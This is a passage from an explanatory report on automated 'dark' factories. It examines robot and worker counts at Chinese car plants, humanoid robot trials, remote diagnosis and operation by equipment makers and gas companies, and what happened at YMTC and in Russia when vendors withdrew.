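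Every applicant, even for the basic tier, must have a group of specialists in smart manufacturing, however automated its workshops are. An excellent-tier factory must also have a training system for people with several kinds of technical skill, and a leading-tier factory must develop top experts and offer guidance to other companies.

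## Zeekr and the Chinese car plants: which workshops are dark

Chinese carmakers also use the term "dark factory". The plant foreign reporters have described in most detail belongs to Zeekr, an electric-car brand of the Geely group, and is at Hangzhou Bay in the eastern city of Ningbo. It opened in 2021 and can make about 300,000 cars a year. Reporters who have visited describe only the welding shop as dark. In a video filmed at the plant, The Wall Street Journal also applies the term to one area, where so few people work that the lights could in theory be turned off.

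The plant had 500 robots when it opened and 820 by April 2025, according to The Star's *China has an army of robots on its side*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Most of them weld. EV Design and Manufacturing reported more than 300 robots in areas such as welding in 2021, and Carsifu's *Zeekr Intelligent Factory*, an account of a media tour, counts 703 in the welding shop.

### From aluminum ingot to finished car

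In the casting shop, robot carts bring aluminum ingots to an elevator, which lifts them to a furnace at the top of a 12-meter-tall machine. The machine casts the molten metal into body panels and other parts. Carsifu gives the automation rate here as 100%, but AFP's *Foreign carmakers strive for 'China Speed' to stay in race* (2025) describes foremen supervising a robot arm as it cooled a new casting in water and passed it to the next machine. More carts and an occasional forklift driven by a person take the parts to a warehouse.

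Stamping presses turn sheet metal into panels. Carsifu describes a fully enclosed line with five automatic steps, where one mold can make several different parts. Visitors say little about who works there.

In the welding shop, hundreds of robot arms work in teams of up to 16 to join the panels into bodies. Carsifu again gives an automation rate of 100% and describes the shop's management as "unmanned". But Buckley (2026), in *We've been inside the Chinese EV factory where robots outnumber people*, reports 100 people, mostly on monitoring and maintenance, working alongside 900 robots. Both accounts can be true if the 100% means robots make every weld.

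A shop this size needs maintenance staff even if its robots rarely fail. If each of the 900 robots ran for 5,000 hours on average before it needed a person, one of them would need attention every five and a half hours. A group of 16 robots that cannot work with one missing would stop about every 13 days.

Before painting, workers run gloved hands over each body and sand down tiny imperfections. Final assembly needs the most people. Buckley reports that more than 800 work there, in a hall of over 150,000 square meters. She saw them polishing cars and checking the paint and the gaps between panels. They also install parts that require dexterity, such as wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through the car. Zeekr lets buyers choose among millions of configurations of a single model, so consecutive cars may need different parts.

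Near the end of the line, a dozen cameras photograph each car. Within seconds, software compares the pictures with images of correctly assembled cars and alerts the staff to any difference. The car then goes through a series of inspection lines, including a road test and a rain test, with a checklist of more than 3,000 items. "Most of our colleagues' jobs involve sitting in front of a computer monitor," Zeekr worker Pinky Wu told the New York Times.

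### Why cables and surface finish are difficult

Welding suits robots because the panels are stiff and clamps hold them in the same place every time. Six numbers, three for position and three for angle, fully describe where a stiff part is. Once a camera has measured those numbers or a clamp has fixed them, the robot can locate every point on the part and repeat a stored movement.

A cable bends differently depending on how it was packed, where the robot grips it and what it has already touched, and holding one end doesn't determine where the other end is. A wiring harness also has many branches, which the installer has to feed through openings in the body. The installer then has to press clips into holes and push plugs together until they lock, often with a hand or a panel blocking the view. If a robot had to make 50 such connections and had a 99% chance of getting each one right, it would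 complete the harness without an error only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per connection, the figure would be 95%.

Lu Peng, director of final assembly technology at the state-owned carmaker FAW, said in Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) that conventional robots depend on preset programs and fixed paths, usually suit only one situation and have little understanding of their surroundings. *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites a forecast that a carmaker may fully automate assembly by 2030, but names wiring harnesses and cockpit assembly as two problems that humanoid robots are unlikely to solve soon.

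Sanding is also difficult, because the robot has to control how hard it presses on a curved surface and stop when a bump is gone. It can't sand accurately just by moving to a programmed position. The paint on a Xiaomi car averages 120 micrometers thick, according to DirectIndustry (2024), so an arm that is off by a tenth of a millimeter has missed by almost the full thickness of the paint. The bumps are also in different places on each body, so the robot has to find them first. A worker can find a bump by hand, judge it and check the result in a few seconds.

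### How many people it takes to build a car

AFP put the Zeekr workforce at about 2,500 in April 2025, and Buckley put it at 1,700 a year later. The plant kept adding robots in between, but they probably don't account for a drop of 800, because most of the robots are in the welding shop, which employs only 100 people. One count may include contractors, such as drivers and cleaners, that the other leaves out.

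The two reporters may also have visited different plants. *The car of the future*, Ziyo's report for Uzbekistan's state news agency, describes a Zeekr factory on Meishan Island, which is also in Ningbo and can also make 300,000 cars a year. AFP says only that the plant its reporter visited was near Ningbo.

If 2,500 people each worked 2,000 hours a year and made 300,000 cars, each car would take about 17 hours of labor. With 1,700 people it would take about 11. The workers may put in more hours than that, since a forklift driver told the New York Times that he worked 12-hour shifts. At an average of 3,000 hours a year, 2,500 people would spend 25 hours on each car. Buckley's figure of 15 hours to assemble a car is presumably the time a car spends on the line, so it can't be compared with these labor hours.

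These estimates also all assume a plant running at full capacity. Mahlangu (2026), in *The new EV benchmark*, visited the plant in May 2026 on a day when Zeekr planned to make about 300 cars, a quarter of the daily maximum of 1,200. If all 1,700 workers had worked eight hours that day, each car would have taken about 45 hours of labor. Zeekr probably had fewer people on duty, but a plant cannot cut its maintenance staff in proportion to its output.

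Buckley compares Zeekr with Nissan's plant in Sunderland, England, which makes a similar number of cars with more than 6,000 workers. She writes that Sunderland has one robot for every six to ten workers, which works out at 600 to 1,000 robots. Zeekr has about as many, so the number of robots can't explain why Nissan employs over three times as many people. Zeekr's factory is newer, and electric cars have no combustion engine to install. The companies may also count different jobs or buy different parts from suppliers.

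The comparison also depends on the output figure used. At capacity, Zeekr would make 176 cars per worker per year, against about 50 at Sunderland. At 300 cars a day for 250 days, it would make only 44. The 300-car figure comes from one quiet day, which is a poor basis for a yearly estimate, but the difference shows how much of Zeekr's apparent lead depends on how many cars it sells.

### Xiaomi, Geely, GAC and Changan

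Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing allows a firmer estimate of labor per car because it was running at full capacity when a reporter visited in mid-2025. Nikkei Asia's *China's Xiaomi takes on Tesla, armed with 1,000 EV factory robots* reports two shifts of 1,000 people and a car every 76 seconds. With 1,000 people on duty at a time, each car takes about 21 hours of labor. Kamil (2025), in *A Trip To The Xiaomi EV Factory In Beijing, China*, gives a slower rate of 40 cars an hour, which would mean 25 hours of labor per car.

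NUMMI, the GM-Toyota plant in California, also needed 21 hours per car in the 1980s, with far fewer robots. NUMMI's car was simpler, and Xiaomi's workers also cast large parts and assemble battery packs. Even so, the labor in each car is still nowhere near zero.

The company's claims about automation vary, as they do for its phone factory. Kamil's guides said that the "key processes" were 100% automated. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), Lei Jun said in a February 2026 broadcast that the plant had achieved 100% automation in assembly and inspection, with 600 to 700 robots. He may have meant only the body, since it is hard to see what 1,000 people per shift would be doing if he meant the whole car. Nikkei Asia reports that robots build the frames without human help and fit the doors in a minute, and DirectIndustry describes fully automatic fitting of doors, hoods and fenders to within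 half a millimeter.

Other Chinese plants are reputed to be dark, but there is little published evidence about their staff. Xinhua's *Inside Xi'an's Smart "Lights-Out" Car Factory* (2026) describes a Geely plant as running around the clock. China Daily reported in late 2025 that lights are "rarely needed" at a plant run by GAC Aion, the electric brand of a state-owned carmaker in Guangzhou. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chongqing plant owned by the carmaker Changan as "dimly lit" and able in theory to operate without human labor.

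| Plant | Output | Robots | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeekr, Ningbo | Up to 300,000 cars a year | 820 in April 2025 | 1,700 or 2,500 |
| Xiaomi, Beijing | A car every 76 seconds | 600 to 1,000 | 1,000 on each of two shifts |
| Geely, Xi'an | Up to 300,000 cars a year | Not reported | Not reported |
| GAC Aion, Guangzhou | A car every 53 seconds | Not reported | Not reported |
| Changan, Chongqing | A car every 60 seconds | Over 2,000, including driverless vehicles | Not reported |
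| Nissan, Sunderland | About 300,000 cars a year | 600 to 1,000, by calculation | Over 6,000 |

It is hard to tell from these speeds how many people work in a plant. To make 300,000 cars a year, any plant that runs 20 hours a day for 250 days has to finish one a minute, whether people or robots build them. The robot counts may also be too high. Grant-Chapman and colleagues, writing for the Washington think tank CSIS, warn that Chinese firms have a reason to exaggerate their robot purchases because governments subsidize those purchases.

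### Humanoid robots on the line

Carmakers hope that humanoid robots can take over some of the work that fixed robots cannot do. The Chinese company UBTech ran an early test in July 2024, when its 135-centimeter Walker S Lite spent 21 days moving materials at a Geely factory, which Shenzhen Government Online identifies as Zeekr's in Ningbo. *Humanoids in factories share knowledge as they learn* (Ma, 2025) reports that the robot moved slowly, relied on QR codes to find its way and was 20% as efficient as a human worker.

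UBTech's next model was 25% faster, which would raise the efficiency from 20% to 25% if that speed carried over fully to the same job. By March 2025 Zeekr had dozens of UBTech humanoids carrying loads, sorting parts, handling soft film and checking quality. China Daily's *UBTECH robots transform production at Zeekr factory* (2025) describes this as training and gives no success rates.

Some of the early use of humanoid robots in car plants was for show. The New York Times reported that in 2024 officials in Beijing told major carmakers to rent the robots and submit videos of them working in assembly plants. The videos took many attempts, and the robots did only basic tasks such as sorting parts.

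Xiaomi's first trial, in early 2026, used two humanoid robots at a station that fastens self-tapping nuts. The robots took nuts from a feeder and placed them in a fixture, and the station then tightened them automatically (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Placing a nut is hard because the grooves inside it must line up, the robot may grip it at a slightly different angle each time, and a magnetic pin pulls on it.

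| Date | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Loading nuts for three hours | 90.2% success, within the 76-second cycle |
| July 2026 | Loading nuts | 98% success, one point below human workers |
| July 2026 | Sorting side covers for center consoles | 90% success |
| July 2026 | Folding and returning parts bins | 90% success |
| November 2026 | Sorting side covers for eight hours | Met the shift's production requirement |

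At a 90.2% success rate, a robot working to a 76-second cycle fails about every 13 minutes. At 98%, it fails about once an hour, or seven or eight times in an eight-hour shift, while a person with a 99% success rate fails about four times. The robot's improvement over four months is large, but it may need somebody else's help to fix a badly placed nut, which a person usually notices and fixes.

Xiaomi did not publish how often operators stepped in during its robots' first trial, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). The company's president, Lu Weibing, called the robots "interns". Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi's July announcement also omitted cycle time, uptime and level of autonomy.

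The side covers are a more interesting test than the nuts because they are large, irregular and flexible. The robot takes a particular cover out of a bin and slots it into a rack. *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单* (辛, 2026) reports that when a cover does not go in, the robot senses the resistance, changes its posture slightly and tries again. When the robot leans to reach a distant cover, it steadies itself with a hand on the edge of the bin. Xiaomi released 15 minutes of uncut video of the job in July.

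In November, Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reported that the latest robot had worked an eight-hour shift at this station for the first time and corrected its own errors. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) says that two robots covered the shift and reports doubts about how autonomous they were in the video. These doubts are reasonable because Grant-Chapman and colleagues found that many humanoid demonstrations need a remote human pilot. If the robots did work autonomously, the shift is a clear advance on the three-hour trial in March.

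Few humanoids work in factories so far. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research's estimate that companies shipped more than 22,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, of which 12.8%, or about 2,800, went to manufacturing. By comparison, Chinese factories installed 354,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree, said in August that his company's robots in car plants were limited to simple assembly and were less efficient than people. Wang had a commercial interest in saying the opposite, so his remark is strong evidence about Unitree's robots, though not about Xiaomi's.

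### Changing to a new model

Carsifu reports that Zeekr's welding line can make six models on three platforms, the shared structures under different cars. As at Midea's washing-machine plant, the line can switch between models by itself only if engineers have already prepared a program for each, so adding a seventh model takes much more work than switching among the existing six.

Engineers first decide which robot will make which weld, and in what order. They usually program the movements in simulation software so the line can keep building existing cars. Technicians then install clamps and grippers that fit the new panels. Real fixtures and robots never match the simulation exactly, so the engineers have to run each program slowly on the line, correct the positions and check that neighboring arms don't collide. They also cut open or scan trial welds to test their strength before production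 begins.

Visitors to Zeekr's plant do not report who does this work or how long it takes. If each of 703 robots needed one day of an engineer's time on the floor, 20 engineers would need about 35 working days, or about 105 at three days per robot. A company can spread the work over weekends and night shifts, but then those hours are not available for production or maintenance.

Chinese carmakers have to refit their lines for new models more often than their older rivals. According to AFP, young Chinese brands take 24 to 30 months to bring out a new model, compared with 48 to 54 for established carmakers, and Zeekr has developed some in 15. Cang Yu, a vice-president of the robot maker Galaxy General, told Gasgoo that refitting a conventional line takes so long that a company may not recover the cost before the next model arrives. Cang's company sells robots meant to avoid this problem, so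 he has an interest in stressing it.

Large castings leave less welding to reprogram. Nikkei Asia reports that one casting at the rear of a Xiaomi car replaces 72 parts that would otherwise need welding at 840 points. But if the next model has a different rear structure, Xiaomi has to make a new die for the casting machine, and toolmakers have to fit and test it.

Xiaomi can switch paint colors in about 40 minutes, according to DirectIndustry. If the paint line had to stop for each switch, it would lose about 32 cars at the plant's normal rate, so it would make sense to paint cars of the same color in batches. A new painting process takes far longer. At a plant in Hefei that the carmaker JAC built with Huawei, staff spent six months training and refining AI models before robots could paint bodies in two colors at once, the plant manager told China Daily.

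Humanoids might shorten some changeovers, because a robot with hands can use fixtures and bins designed for people. UBTech's head of research, Jiao Jichao, told Ma that once one of its robots learns a task, the whole fleet can do it instantly. But Wang said that Unitree's robots need retraining for each new task, which makes deploying them inefficient. Engineers still have to teach a skill to one robot before the others can copy it.

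## Repair knowledge moves to the equipment maker

Unlike Fanuc and Xiaomi, most factories buy their equipment and have no in-house designers to call when it breaks down. Many now get a diagnosis from the machine's maker, whose remote service center may be on another continent. A plant with this help may need fewer experts, but somebody still has to fit the new part, and the owner comes to depend on a company it does not control.

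### Zero Down Time

Fanuc calls its remote diagnosis service Zero Down Time, or ZDT. The project began in 2014 with General Motors, which had about 30,000 robots worldwide, and GM first tried it at its Orion plant in Michigan in 2015. Cisco, the networking company, hosted the data. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Zero Downtime*, which draws on interviews at GM and Fanuc, describes how a worn part leads to a repair:

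1. The robot's controller records measurements such as the torque of each motor. They travel over the plant's network to a server in the plant and from there to the cloud, about 1.5 megabytes per robot per day.
2. Software in the cloud analyzes the data every day and looks for small changes over many days.
3. The result goes to Fanuc first and then by email to the people responsible at the plant.
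4. Somebody at the plant inspects the robot and repairs it during a planned stop.

Fanuc's service center also receives the alert, so that it can send parts and support before the robot fails, according to FANUC America (2016).

The method works because robots repeat the same movements. If an arm makes the same movement a thousand times a day and its motor needs slightly more torque each week, friction is probably rising in the joint it drives. The likely source is the reducer, the gearbox that turns the motor's fast rotation into slow movement of the arm. Jason Tsai, a vice president at Fanuc America, told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that the service could predict reducer trouble from causes as ordinary as contaminated grease, as well as wear on every tooth of a gear.

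Fanuc's current catalog, FANUC (2025), adds controllers running out of memory and faults in motor-driven spot-welding guns. It does not list the broken cables that troubled Fanuc's own cabinet factory. A wire that fails intermittently gives the software less evidence than a gear that wears gradually.

Tsai said the service had to give carmakers at least three weeks' warning. That is ample for a car plant with regular planned stops, but it would not fully protect a 30-day unattended run. If a reducer were going to fail on day 25, the first warning might come on day 4, after everybody has left.

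GM also had to send people to connect the robots. Someone loaded new software into each older controller by hand, which took about 20 minutes. Some robots that were 20 or more years old lacked the computing power to run it.

### What the service has prevented

In April 2017 GM's director of global automation said the company had avoided 100 potential robot failures in two years, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Cuts Down Time with 7,500 Connected Robots* (2017). At about the same time, another GM manager gave Automotive Manufacturing Solutions a figure of just over 50, possibly because he counted only failures that would have stopped production. Automotive News Europe's *GM's smart manufacturing means more robots* (2018) reported that by August 2018 GM had more than 13,000 robots in 54 plants on the service.

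Fanuc's latest figures for prevented stoppages conflict. The company claims twice as many in its Japanese catalog as its subsidiary FANUC America does in the brochure *ZDT (Zero Down Time)*, although the brochure's figures are five months newer.

| Date | Robots connected | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | About 7,500 at GM | 100 potential failures avoided | IndustryWeek |
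| March 2018 | Over 16,000 in the car industry | Over 1,300 hours of stoppages avoided | Robotics and Automation News |
| July 2025 | Over 40,000 | Over 4,000 stoppages prevented | FANUC |
| December 2025 | Over 35,000 | Over 2,000 stoppages prevented | FANUC America |

The early figures are at least consistent in size. GM said an unplanned stop could last six to eight hours, so 1,300 hours would amount to roughly 160 to 220 stops.

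If the number of connected robots rose steadily from zero in 2015 to 40,000 in 2025, Fanuc monitored them for about 200,000 robot-years and prevented one stoppage for every 50 robot-years. At that rate, a plant with 820 robots, like Zeekr's in April 2025, would avoid about 16 stoppages a year. A single robot can halt a line, and Cisco's *General Motors prevents factory downtime with connected machines* cites a cost of $15,000 to $50,000 a minute for unplanned downtime at a carmaker, though Cisco was selling part of the solution.

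The share of breakdowns that the service catches is harder to estimate. Preventing 4,000 stoppages would mean catching 20% of breakdowns if each connected robot would otherwise have broken down once every ten years, but 4% if once every two years. GM had no baseline because it had no specific figures for robot-related downtime when it began, and Fanuc's totals leave out the failures that the software missed.

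### Gas plants with an operator at home

Industrial gas companies have gone further than robot makers, because they can restart a plant remotely as well as diagnose it. They often build a small plant beside a steel mill or chemical works and pipe the gas in. The customer buys oxygen or nitrogen and doesn't need to know how to run the equipment.

The American company Air Products was already doing this in 2002 under the name "unattended operation with remote access". The Wall Street Journal reported that a plant sent a signal when a motor overheated or a valve stuck, and safety systems shut the plant down if the danger was immediate. An operator at home, who looked after several plants in the region, first tried to restart the process over a telephone line. If that failed, the operator drove to the site. These plants had never employed more than a few people per shift, so the savings at each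 were small, but Air Products had many of them.

The French gas company Air Liquide opened a €20 million center near Lyon that could stop or restart 22 plants in France and adjust their output to demand (Air Liquide, 2017). Linde, another gas company, now runs more than 1,200 plants from 12 centers, with one operator for every ten plants (Hazzam, 2026, *Realised Benefits from AI Plant Controls*). At that ratio, about 120 operators would be on duty at a time, compared with 1,200 if each plant had one person on site.

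Hazzam, who works for the Linde unit that sells this technology, reports that reliability rose from 99.1% to 99.8% within five years. If reliability means the share of time a plant runs, downtime fell from about 79 hours a year per plant to about 18. Maintenance costs fell by only 9%, much less than the cut in operators that such a ratio allows, so remote control saves far more operating work than maintenance work.

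Like the Baosteel and Ansteel plants in China, gas plants suit remote operation because the product rarely changes. But the industry limits what an operator can do remotely. The Asia Industrial Gases Association's *Unmanned Air Gas Plants* (2022), guidelines shared by trade associations in Europe, America and Japan, rules out any remote or automatic reset of an emergency shutdown, because the operator may not know everything that has gone wrong. It also advises against a remote restart after certain other stops, such as those caused by excessive vibration, until somebody has investigated on site. The vibration may come from a failing bearing, and restarting the machine could wreck it.

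The guidelines define an unmanned plant as one that operates for any period without anyone present who is qualified to respond to an emergency, though other people may well be there. Truck drivers who come to fill their trailers are often the most frequent visitors, and the guidelines call for training them in emergency procedures.

Remote support jobs can still require a lot of travel. Air Products recently advertised for an *Operations Specialist* to work from home and give first-line support to seven installations in Michigan, Tennessee, Missouri and North Carolina. The company describes the job as "fully remote", but the specialist spends about half of the time traveling to sites.

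### Repairs with somebody else's hands

The German company Trumpf makes machines that cut and bend sheet metal. It solves about 70% of its customers' technical problems without a visit, according to Hönl in *Remote, smart und proactive*, an October 2025 article on the company's website. An undated Trumpf sales page gives a rate of 85%, or more than 2,500 cases a month, with 40 support technicians available around the clock.

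At the lower rate, the same workload would need twice as many visits and twice as many field service engineers. At 85%, the 2,500 cases imply about 2,940 in total and 440 visits a month. At 70%, that total would need about 880 visits. The pages may cover different countries, and a company can also raise its rate by counting simple questions as cases.

A repair "without a visit" can still need someone at the factory to work on the machine. In one of Hönl's examples, rapid acceleration slowly loosens the mounting of a laser's cutting head. The service center spots the anomaly in the data and tells the user to tighten the mounting. In another, a maintenance technician with a faulty bending machine follows illustrated instructions to lubricate a part, remove the housing cover, test a sensor and check a belt. If the instructions aren't enough, a Trumpf specialist can watch through a phone or smart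 glasses and talk the technician through the repair.

With this kind of remote service, the person at the machine needs to know less. But a laser cutter that stops at 2 a.m. in an empty workshop will stand idle until the morning shift, even if Trumpf identifies the loose mounting within minutes. Corey Greenwald had the same problem at Hard Milling Solutions.

### Why owners hand over the diagnosis

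Marty Linn, GM's manager for advanced automation, asked Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, "Who knows the machines better than the people who make them?" Makers can also learn from far more machines than any one customer owns. Suppose a certain fault occurs once in every 500 years of running a machine. In a workshop with 20 machines, the fault will occur once in 25 years, and by then everyone who remembers the last time will probably have retired. A maker that monitors 40,000 machines will detect it 80 times a year, and can train software to recognize it.

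TRUMPF says on its sales page that it learns from past cases on thousands of machines to detect the same failures elsewhere. Linde Engineering's *Maximizing Plant Availability* likewise cites experience from about 1,000 of the company's own plants, where an average air separation unit has 500 sensors.

Pooling also makes better use of scarce specialists. An expert in laser optics might have a few hours of work a month at one factory but a full-time job at a service center. The case for pooling is strongest for rare faults on standard machines and weaker for a line the customer designed itself, such as Xiaomi's, because the maker of each machine may know little about how the machines affect one another.

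### Whether local skill disappears

An owner who leaves diagnosis to a vendor may lose the people who could do it. MacDuffie and Krafcik had already seen something similar in car plants, where vendors debugged new equipment and took much of what they learned with them. With remote service, the problem could last for a machine's whole life.

The most direct evidence comes from Marty Martin, a manager at Air Liquide, in *Air Liquide digitalizes to compete and serve customers* (Montague, 2018). Martin had introduced software 20 years earlier that adjusted many process settings at once. He thought it worked well, but warned that operators might understand less about how the plant worked because the software was taking care of it. This is one manager's impression, not a measurement, but it is notable because he was arguing for more automation at the time.

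He attributes the loss of practice to automatic control, which is a separate change from moving the operator to another city. An operator who sits in the plant's own control room while software makes every adjustment would lose practice too. Linde's newer AI control system goes further by retraining its model of a plant on recent data, and Hazzam presents its lower demand for process-control expertise as a selling point. Linde installed it at one chemical complex in eight weeks without visiting the site. An engineer still chooses among the trained models, and an operator decides when to switch to a new one.

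Remote work may give operators more practice with emergencies. Suppose each gas plant trips four times a year and five operators cover all the shifts. Each operator would handle less than one trip a year if the team looked after one plant, but eight if it looked after ten. That is still little practice. According to Honeywell's *OTS Through the cloud at Linde*, a vendor's account, startups and upsets are so rare that Linde trains its remote operators on simulators, much as airlines train pilots.

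Visiting technicians have the opposite problem, because they see more sites but know each one less well. The Asia Industrial Gases Association warns that different groups of contractors and technicians usually maintain an unmanned plant, and that one group may not know what another has done. It therefore insists on detailed written records. Without a resident mechanic who might remember that somebody replaced a valve last month, a visiting technician has to find that out from the log.

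Air Liquide expected its jobs to change accordingly. "Real-time pilots" would monitor plants and answer alarms, analysts would look for early signs of trouble, and "multi-technicians" would work on more kinds of equipment than before. Martin expected the company eventually to treat any human intervention in a process as an incident to investigate. Samuel Pierson treated breakdowns at ABA-PGT in much the same way.

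On this evidence, repair skill has moved and become more specialized, while everyday knowledge of a particular plant has probably declined. The gas companies employ all of these people directly, so they can reassign them if the arrangement fails. A factory that relies on another company's service center has less freedom to reassign staff.

### YMTC after the American engineers left

In October 2022 Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large chipmaker in Wuhan, China, lost much of its support from equipment vendors within days. YMTC makes flash memory, the chips that store data in phones and solid-state drives. New US rules barred Chinese companies from buying advanced American chipmaking equipment and restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China. Three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, began to pull out their staff or prepared to do so,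 according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*.

SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* reports that dozens of support staff were leaving and that the companies paused upgrades to their tools. YMTC also lost some of its in-house expertise. To avoid breaking the rules, it let some core employees with US citizenship resign, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up may* (2022).

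Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* predicted that YMTC would eventually have to reduce or even stop production if its own employees could not install and fix the tools, and nobody outside the company knew whether they could.

YMTC kept operating, and in the second quarter of 2026 it supplied 14% of the world's flash memory by storage capacity and entered the top three suppliers for the first time, according to China Economic Review's *China's YMTC takes place among global top three flash-memory suppliers* (2026). Its shipments were 22% higher than a year earlier. *Ambitious growth plans ahead of IPO*, on the news site it-daily, reports that YMTC used 98% of its factory capacity in the first quarter of 2026.

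According to the same article, YMTC's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was only 5.45% in 2023, the first full year after the withdrawal. It rose to 35.3% in 2025 and 76.77% in early 2026. Memory prices explain much of this change, since they were very low in 2023 and then rose sharply with demand from AI data centers. Shipments better indicate whether the machines were running, although they don't show how often tools broke down or how many chips YMTC had to scrap.

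After Lam suspended equipment and services to customers in mainland China, YMTC seems to have kept going partly by finding other vendors. Two people familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that YMTC worked with Chinese equipment companies to develop replacements for crucial parts in its Lam machines. By September 2024, Chinese suppliers such as AMEC, Naura and Piotech handled a growing share of major production steps, but YMTC still relied on key tools from Lam and the Dutch company ASML, according to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024). Unless Lam had quietly resumed service, someone else had been maintaining the Lam machines for almost two years.

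YMTC now plans to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers (Wang, 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*). At least 30% would still come from abroad, and advanced flash memory still depends on foreign tools, according to Li (2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*). Baptista reports that YMTC's parent company also warned investors about export controls and disrupted supplies in its prospectus for a stock-market listing.

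YMTC had large resources, so its survival is weak evidence of how a small factory would fare if its robot supplier went bankrupt. But it is evidence that a complex plant need not fail soon after its vendors leave. Tools that already work can keep working while engineers learn to repair them. Installing new kinds of tools without the maker is probably harder, and YMTC's spending on domestic equipment suggests that it did not want to depend on foreign help to expand.

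### Machine tools in Russia

Western and Japanese machine-tool makers announced they were leaving Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. One of the largest, the German-Japanese company DMG Mori, had a factory in Ulyanovsk. DMG Mori says it halted all production, sales, service, training and deliveries of spare parts that month "without exception".

The break was less complete than at YMTC. According to Leave Russia, a database that tracks companies' exits, a Moscow court decision records that DMG Mori's Russian subsidiary delivered machine components in July and August 2022. The customer belonged to a group that makes engines for military aircraft. *Russian military-industrial complex continued receiving German machine tools*, by the Russian investigative outlet Agentstvo, cites a source close to the Russian management who said that sales and service had continued and that the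 parent company knew. DMG Mori has said it neither sold nor imported machines after February 24, 2022, but had to honor prewar contracts.

Some of the skill probably stayed in the country too. DMG Mori's Russian workforce fell from nearly 200 people to 9, Agentstvo reported, but people who had serviced its machines kept their knowledge after losing their jobs. In spring 2022 a former sales director founded a new machine-tool company in the same industrial zone as the Ulyanovsk factory.

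Russian buyers found other routes to machines and parts. C4ADS (2024), a report from a Washington research group, describes brokers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates who supplied Russian dealers and the former subsidiaries of foreign makers, sometimes with used equipment. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Russian machine tool industry* puts China's share of Russia's foreign machine tools at 20% before the invasion and 62% by the end of 2022, when China also supplied more than half of the spare parts. As a party to the war, Ukraine has reasons to stress Russia's dependence, but a rise in China's share is plausible.

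Some existing repair knowledge can remain useful after a switch to Chinese machines. StateWatch, a Ukrainian investigative group, found that almost all the machines in a Russian dealer's February 2025 catalog had Fanuc or Siemens controls. Siemens told the group that it had not supplied sanctioned goods to Russia. A technician who knew a Fanuc control could apply much of that knowledge to a Chinese machine that used one.

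It is hard to tell how production fared. Russia's imports of computer-controlled machine tools rose by 33% in the first ten months of 2023, according to a study summarized in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia new report shows expansion of Western-made CNC machines imports*. Arms factories may have been expanding, or they may have been replacing machines they could no longer repair. Jamestown Foundation's *Lagging production of machine tools and parts plagues Russian military-industrial complex* finds that sanctions severely reduced access to critical parts from the usual suppliers and left growing deficits. Russia is a poor test of what happens when vendors disappear completely, because parts and service kept arriving. It is better evidence that service may be far from over when a vendor announces its withdrawal.

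### Who controls the machine

In response to the leaks, DMG Mori says it is installing more devices that stop a machine from working if somebody moves it without permission. According to Agentstvo, the company also told the Financial Times in 2023 that it was developing a way to track its machines and remotely disable any used to make weapons.

Few people outside Russia will object to that use, but the same devices give a maker power over every customer whose machine has one. An owner who wants to sell a machine, or move it to another building, may need the maker's approval before it will run again. A lights-out factory would be especially vulnerable to this power because it may have nobody who knows how to run the machines another way.

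Owners also lose some protection when they save money by stocking fewer spare parts. GM told the Chicago conference in 2017 that it could order parts when the data showed wear instead of storing them at the factory. This works if the parts arrive within the three weeks of warning that Fanuc promises. But a factory that orders this way can't keep running for months after a vendor stops delivering, as it could with full shelves.

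Remote service also gives attackers a way in, and the risk depends on which way data flows. The gas industry's guidelines distinguish remote monitoring, in which information only leaves the plant, from remote control, in which commands also enter it. An intruder in a monitoring system might steal production data or suppress a warning, while one in a control system might stop the plant. FANUC America says its data collectors make only outbound connections to the cloud. Gas companies can't do the same because their operators have to restart machines remotely. The guidelines therefore require the emergency shutdown to work independently of any outside communication. They also recommend a plan for losing the remote center, which may involve sending operators back to the plants.

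A factory can avoid the outside connection by running Fanuc's software on its own server, which keeps its data inside the building. According to the catalog, however, this version doesn't include analysis by Fanuc's service staff. The customer gets an automatic diagnosis but has to interpret difficult cases itself, so this safer option requires more expertise on site.

Since September 12, 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given users of connected products, including factory machines, a right to the data those products generate. Users can also tell the company that holds the data to share it with someone else, such as an independent repair firm. The right covers raw data and the information needed to use it, but not the conclusions a maker draws through its own further analysis. A car plant could obtain the torque readings from its robots, but not Fanuc's method for recognizing a failing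 reducer. The act also does not oblige a maker to supply spare parts or send an engineer. A repair firm with readings from only one plant would have seen few failures, so it would need data from many owners before it could compete with the maker's diagnosis.

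## Chip factories: automated wafer handling, human maintenance

Chip factories, known as fabs, already run closer to lights-out than car or phone plants do. The support staff who left YMTC in 2022 had looked after its equipment, and fabs still depend on people most for maintenance. According to *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026), a report in the Korean technology newspaper ETNews, fabs have largely automated core work such as moving wafers but still need people to maintain the machines, supply parts and look after the buildings.

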